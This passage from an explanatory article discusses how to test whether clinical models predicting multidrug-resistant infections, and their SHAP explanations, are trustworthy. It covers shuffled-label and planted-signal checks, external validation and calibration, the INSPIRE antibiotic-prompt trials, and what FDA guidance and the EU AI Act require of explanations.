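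The hospital at Fuenlabrada began screening every patient on admission in June 2013, so that month is the natural dividing line. The group would have to leave out the year of admission. It could train one model on patients from before the change and another on an equal number from after it, and test both on the same later patients. If the test patients differed, a lower score could mean only that recent patients are harder to predict.

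If the older model did much worse, the next step would be to score it separately on MDR cases from the first 48 hours and on later cases. Admission screening mostly affects the early cases. A drop only in those cases would suggest that the model had learned which patients staff used to swab, while a drop in both groups would point to broader changes in patients, treatment or bacteria.

### Removing a suspect variable

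Researchers can remove a variable in two ways. They can keep the trained model and give every patient the same value for that variable. This shows how much the model relies on it, although it may create unrealistic records. Or they can delete the variable and retrain the model, which shows whether other variables can replace it.

Suppose that holding the number of MDR co-patients constant lowers the ROC AUC by eight points, but retraining without that variable lowers it by only one. The original model relied heavily on the number, and the retrained model gets most of the same information from other variables, perhaps the antibiotics that co-patients were taking. The researchers could confirm this by trying to predict the deleted variable from the remaining ones.

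*ARMD-Predict* shows why the second step is needed. Versions with and without a label for each patient's hospital scored almost the same, with a median difference of less than 0.1 points. The public models leave the label out, but other information, such as which tests were ordered, may still identify the hospital. *ARMD-Predict* acknowledges that SHAP can't rule this out. In 13 of the 23 public models, the top SHAP feature concerned earlier resistance, which makes medical sense but may also reflect how often each hospital takes cultures.

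### Shuffled labels

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two simple tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they trained an image model on randomly shuffled labels, so that it had nothing real to learn, and compared the heatmaps explaining its predictions with those from a model trained on the correct labels. In the other, they replaced a trained model's learned weights with random numbers. Some popular methods produced much the same heatmaps after these changes, so those heatmaps depended more on the image than on what the model had learned.

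For an MDR model, the researchers would shuffle the labels among the training patients, retrain the model, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. Suppose ventilation had a SHAP value at least as large as its real one in only three of the 100 shuffled models. The p-value would be (3 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 4%, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for ventilation's rank. If ventilation came first in most of the shuffled models, its real rank might only reflect how common ventilation is in the data.

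The timing of the shuffle is critical at Fuenlabrada, because the label decides where the 2022 and 2025 windows start. Shuffling after cutting the windows breaks the link between the label and the padding, and so hides the fault. A better version uses only patients without MDR:

1. Choose a fifth of these patients at random and give each an invented MDR culture on some day of the stay.
2. Cut everyone's windows by the published rule, treating the invented cases as real.
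3. Train the model and test it on other patients prepared in the same way.

The invented cases are medically no different from the rest, so a sound design should score about 50%. Any score clearly above that would come from the window rule. The researchers could then show clinicians the model's SHAP ranking. If ventilation and carbapenems came first, the explanation would seem sensible even though none of the patients had the illness it appeared to explain.

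### Planted signals

Researchers can also add a false clue to the data and see whether the explanation reveals it. They might invent a feature called "bed number is even" and, in the training data, set it to 1 for 90% of MDR patients and 10% of the others. That feature alone would give a ROC AUC of 90%, so almost any model would learn to use it. They would then assign the feature at random in the test patients. If the ROC AUC fell sharply, the model had relied on the clue, and a faithful explanation should have ranked it first.

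An even bed number is easy to spot as a planted clue because it makes no medical sense. A harder test uses a believable variable, for example by adding a carbapenem on day 3 to the records of a random 40% of the MDR patients. SHAP may correctly attribute much of the prediction to the drug, but the reader cannot tell that the association is false. This test measures how useful the explanation is to a clinician, as well as whether it is faithful to the model.

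In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on images. The methods they tested did poorly when the user didn't know in advance which false signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, as with a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to a false signal in models that didn't use it.

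### Other hospitals

A model that has learned one hospital's practices should do worse at another. *ARMD-Predict* tested models trained only at Stanford on the other three sites. The largest drop it reports was for vancomycin in urine infections, from 83.8% to 73.8% at East Carolina.

They then trained on all four sites together and got similar scores at each. But every hospital had supplied training data, so these scores don't predict performance at a fifth hospital. The team also trained models with one hospital left out, but kept the main results only for Boston. Boston was no longer an independent test because the team had used its scores to choose among the designs. Performance in community hospitals or outside the United States is unknown.

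Testing a model on outside data can also weaken it. *Development and internal-external validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, the study of ventilated patients with chronic lung disease, left out time on the ventilator, earlier antibiotics, tracheotomy and steroid use because the second hospital recorded them poorly. The model therefore lacked some of the best-known risk factors for resistance. The second hospital also had only 17 MDR patients, so each one changed the sensitivity by about six percentage points.

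A fair test of the Fuenlabrada network would be to apply it unchanged to patients in another unit with similar screening. Statisticians often recommend including at least 100 patients with the outcome. If 18% of patients have MDR, that requires about 560 patients in total.

### Calibration on patients the model has not seen

*ARMD-Predict* summarises calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers sort predictions into ten equal ranges of probability and calculate

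ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the range) × |average prediction − observed rate|.

The models trained only at Stanford and tested on later patients had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.32, so their predictions differed from the observed rates by about 32 percentage points on average. After a correction, the reported ECE fell to 0.014. For the four-hospital models, it was 0.006 even before correction.

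The low error figures are less reliable than they look. The team fitted two possible corrections on separate validation patients, which was sound. But it then used the same test patients both to choose among the corrections and the original output for each model and to measure the error. *ARMD-Predict* states that this makes the results optimistic and that they "do not constitute independent validation". The team could have avoided this by choosing on the validation patients and using the test patients only once, at the end.

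The thresholds have the same weakness. For ceftriaxone in inpatient urine cultures, the team looked for a cutoff above which at least 95% of the bacteria were susceptible. Of the susceptible results, 55% fell above the cutoff, and in those cases a doctor could in theory have used a narrower drug. The team found the cutoff and measured its benefit on the same data. For three of the 23 models, more than 95% of all results were susceptible, so predicting susceptibility every time would have met the target without the model.

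A new hospital may have more or less resistance than the training data. The public tool lets users adjust for this with the formula

logit(local risk) = logit(model's risk) − logit(training rate) + logit(local rate).

If the model predicts a 40% risk of resistance, and the resistance rate was 20% in the training data but is 10% locally, the adjusted risk is 23%. In tests on hospitals left out of training, the adjustment reduced the ECE in 15 of 20 cases. These tests used the true resistance rate among the test patients, whereas a hospital using the model would have to rely on last year's figure. The formula also assumes that the features mean the same thing everywhere, which may not hold if one hospital screens every patient and another screens only those at high risk.

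### Running silently on live patients

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions for current patients, but nobody treating them sees the results. *ARMD-Predict* recommends starting this way, with thresholds fixed in advance. Its tool is a research prototype that no hospital has connected to its records system. Nobody has tested it prospectively, even in a silent trial, or shown that it changes prescribing.

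For an MDR model, the software would save each patient's prediction at 8 a.m., along with the inputs available then. Weeks later, the researchers would compare the predictions with the culture results and rebuild the same inputs from the finished records. If the live data showed two MDR co-patients and the finished record showed three, the original training data probably included results that staff would not have had at the time of prediction.

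Silent trials in one unit are slow. The Fuenlabrada records average about 205 patients a year, 37 of them with MDR. At that rate, collecting 100 MDR cases would take almost three years, during which drugs and bacteria may change, so several units would need to take part. A silent trial also can't show whether the predictions help anyone, because nobody acts on them.

### The INSPIRE trials

Randomised trials can answer that last question, and four large ones have tested a simple form of MDR prediction. The first, *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024), assigned 59 American community hospitals to either routine antibiotic advice or the INSPIRE programme. It covered 96,451 adults with pneumonia, including patients from an 18-month period before the programme began.

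In the INSPIRE hospitals, when a doctor ordered a broad antibiotic during the first three days, software estimated the patient's risk of having the resistant or hard-to-treat bacteria that the drug was meant to cover. If the risk was below 10%, a threshold set by an expert panel, a message recommended a standard antibiotic, and the doctor could switch the order with one click or refuse. Compared with routine advice, the programme reduced the use of broad antibiotics by 28.4% (95% confidence interval 22% to 34%). Length of stay and time to intensive care transfer did not differ significantly between the groups.

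*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) reports a 17.4% reduction among 127,403 patients in the same hospitals. Two later trials in 92 hospitals found reductions of 28% for skin infections and 35% for abdominal infections (CIDRAP News, *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*). A follow-up found that 65% to 84% of the reduction lasted for the rest of the hospital stay (ContagionLive, 2025).

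The message gave a risk estimate and a recommendation, with no SHAP chart or heatmap. Doctors therefore don't need an elaborate explanation of each prediction to act on it. The trials can't show whether adding a chart would help, because no group received the same prompts with one. Staff in the INSPIRE hospitals also attended teaching on how the software calculated risk and how common resistant bacteria were locally, and they received reports on their own prescribing. The design can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the teaching and reports.

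The individual risk estimates may not have mattered much either. Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, studied the 36,861 cancer patients in the four trials. Among those with pneumonia or an abdominal infection, the software rated more than 98% as low-risk for MRSA and more than 95% as low-risk for *Pseudomonas*. A message shown for every patient would have reached almost the same group. Much of the benefit may have come from reminding doctors, at the right moment, that these bacteria are uncommon.

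Intensive care patients differ from those in the trials, who were not critically ill. The pneumonia trial also excluded anyone who moved to intensive care within two days of admission. Only 5% of the cancer patients with pneumonia who had a culture grew a bacterium that needed a broad drug, whereas 18% of the Fuenlabrada patients had MDR bacteria. The average Fuenlabrada patient's risk would therefore be well above the 10% threshold.

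It would be unsafe to apply the 10% threshold in intensive care, even though only about 6% of patients without an alarm from the best Fuenlabrada network have MDR. The wrong antibiotic is more dangerous for a patient in septic shock than for someone stable on a ward. The closest evidence is from cancer patients with very low white cell counts, who are also fragile, but the numbers were too small to show a clear effect. INSPIRE also used predictions to hold back broad-spectrum antibiotics, while an MDR alarm usually leads doctors to prescribe them.

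### What US law requires of an explanation

Under a 2016 American law, some decision software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
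2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The guidance isn't legally binding, but it describes how the agency intends to apply the law. In one example, FDA doesn't plan to enforce device rules against software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device. Models that analyse a bacterium's mass spectrum would therefore probably need FDA oversight, however well their predictions were explained.

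For models based on patient records, the fourth condition is the main obstacle. According to FDA, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet it because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The agency also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it expects to increase under time pressure. FDA lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. An MDR alert that tells a doctor which drug to start in septic shock would very likely be a device too, even with a SHAP plot added.

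A daily list of patients to consider for isolation is harder to classify. Staff could discuss it on a morning round, but a delay of several hours might expose other patients. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

When there is time for review, FDA recommends giving the user a plain description of the inputs, the method, the training data and the validation results, and identifying any values missing for the patient. Another of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails because it doesn't properly disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about how the development and validation data differ, and doesn't identify the key variables behind a recommendation. A SHAP plot could identify those variables, but it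 wouldn't explain how the datasets differ, and it would properly disclose the inputs only if it showed all of them.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include medical software that an outside body must assess before sale, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains. EU device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial MDR model would probably count as high-risk.

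Article 13 of the Act requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't require a SHAP plot or any other specific method.

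Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and ignore or stop the system. A hospital could fall short of this even with perfectly faithful explanations if its staff had no practical way to overrule an alarm.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now apply to most medical devices that use AI from 2 August 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, outside product law, they will apply from 2 December 2027.

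The duties may change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main set of rules for medical AI. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that medical devices would then no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could reinstate some of them.

### Reporting standards and the limits of a SHAP plot

Two research standards are more specific than either set of laws. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. Researchers who follow it report where the patients came from, how and when they measured each predictor and the outcome, how they handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including its calibration. PROBAST+AI, which Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2025, helps readers judge whether they can trust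 a study's methods, covering the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

A reader using PROBAST+AI would have to check whether the researchers measured the predictors in the same way for every patient. The time windows in the 2025 Fuenlabrada study would immediately raise concern, because each patient's label determined which days of data the model received. The reader can find this problem by reading the methods carefully, without making a clinical judgement about carbapenems or ventilators.

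The table compares these demands with what a SHAP plot can provide.

| Demand | Source | Does a SHAP plot meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the key variables behind a recommendation | FDA | Largely, if the plot is faithful to the model |
| Disclose the inputs and any missing values | FDA | Partly, since most plots show only the top features |
| Describe the data and the validation results | FDA, AI Act, TRIPOD+AI | No |
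| Leave enough time to review the reasoning | FDA | No |
| Help staff to resist automation bias | AI Act | No, and a persuasive plot may make it worse |
| Measure predictors in the same way for all patients | PROBAST+AI | No |

A company could therefore add a SHAP plot to a model that had learned from padding, and the plot would correctly identify the variables behind each prediction. A regulator who asked only for those variables would have no reason to object. To find the fault, the regulator would need to ask how the company cut the windows or request the results of the invented-case test.
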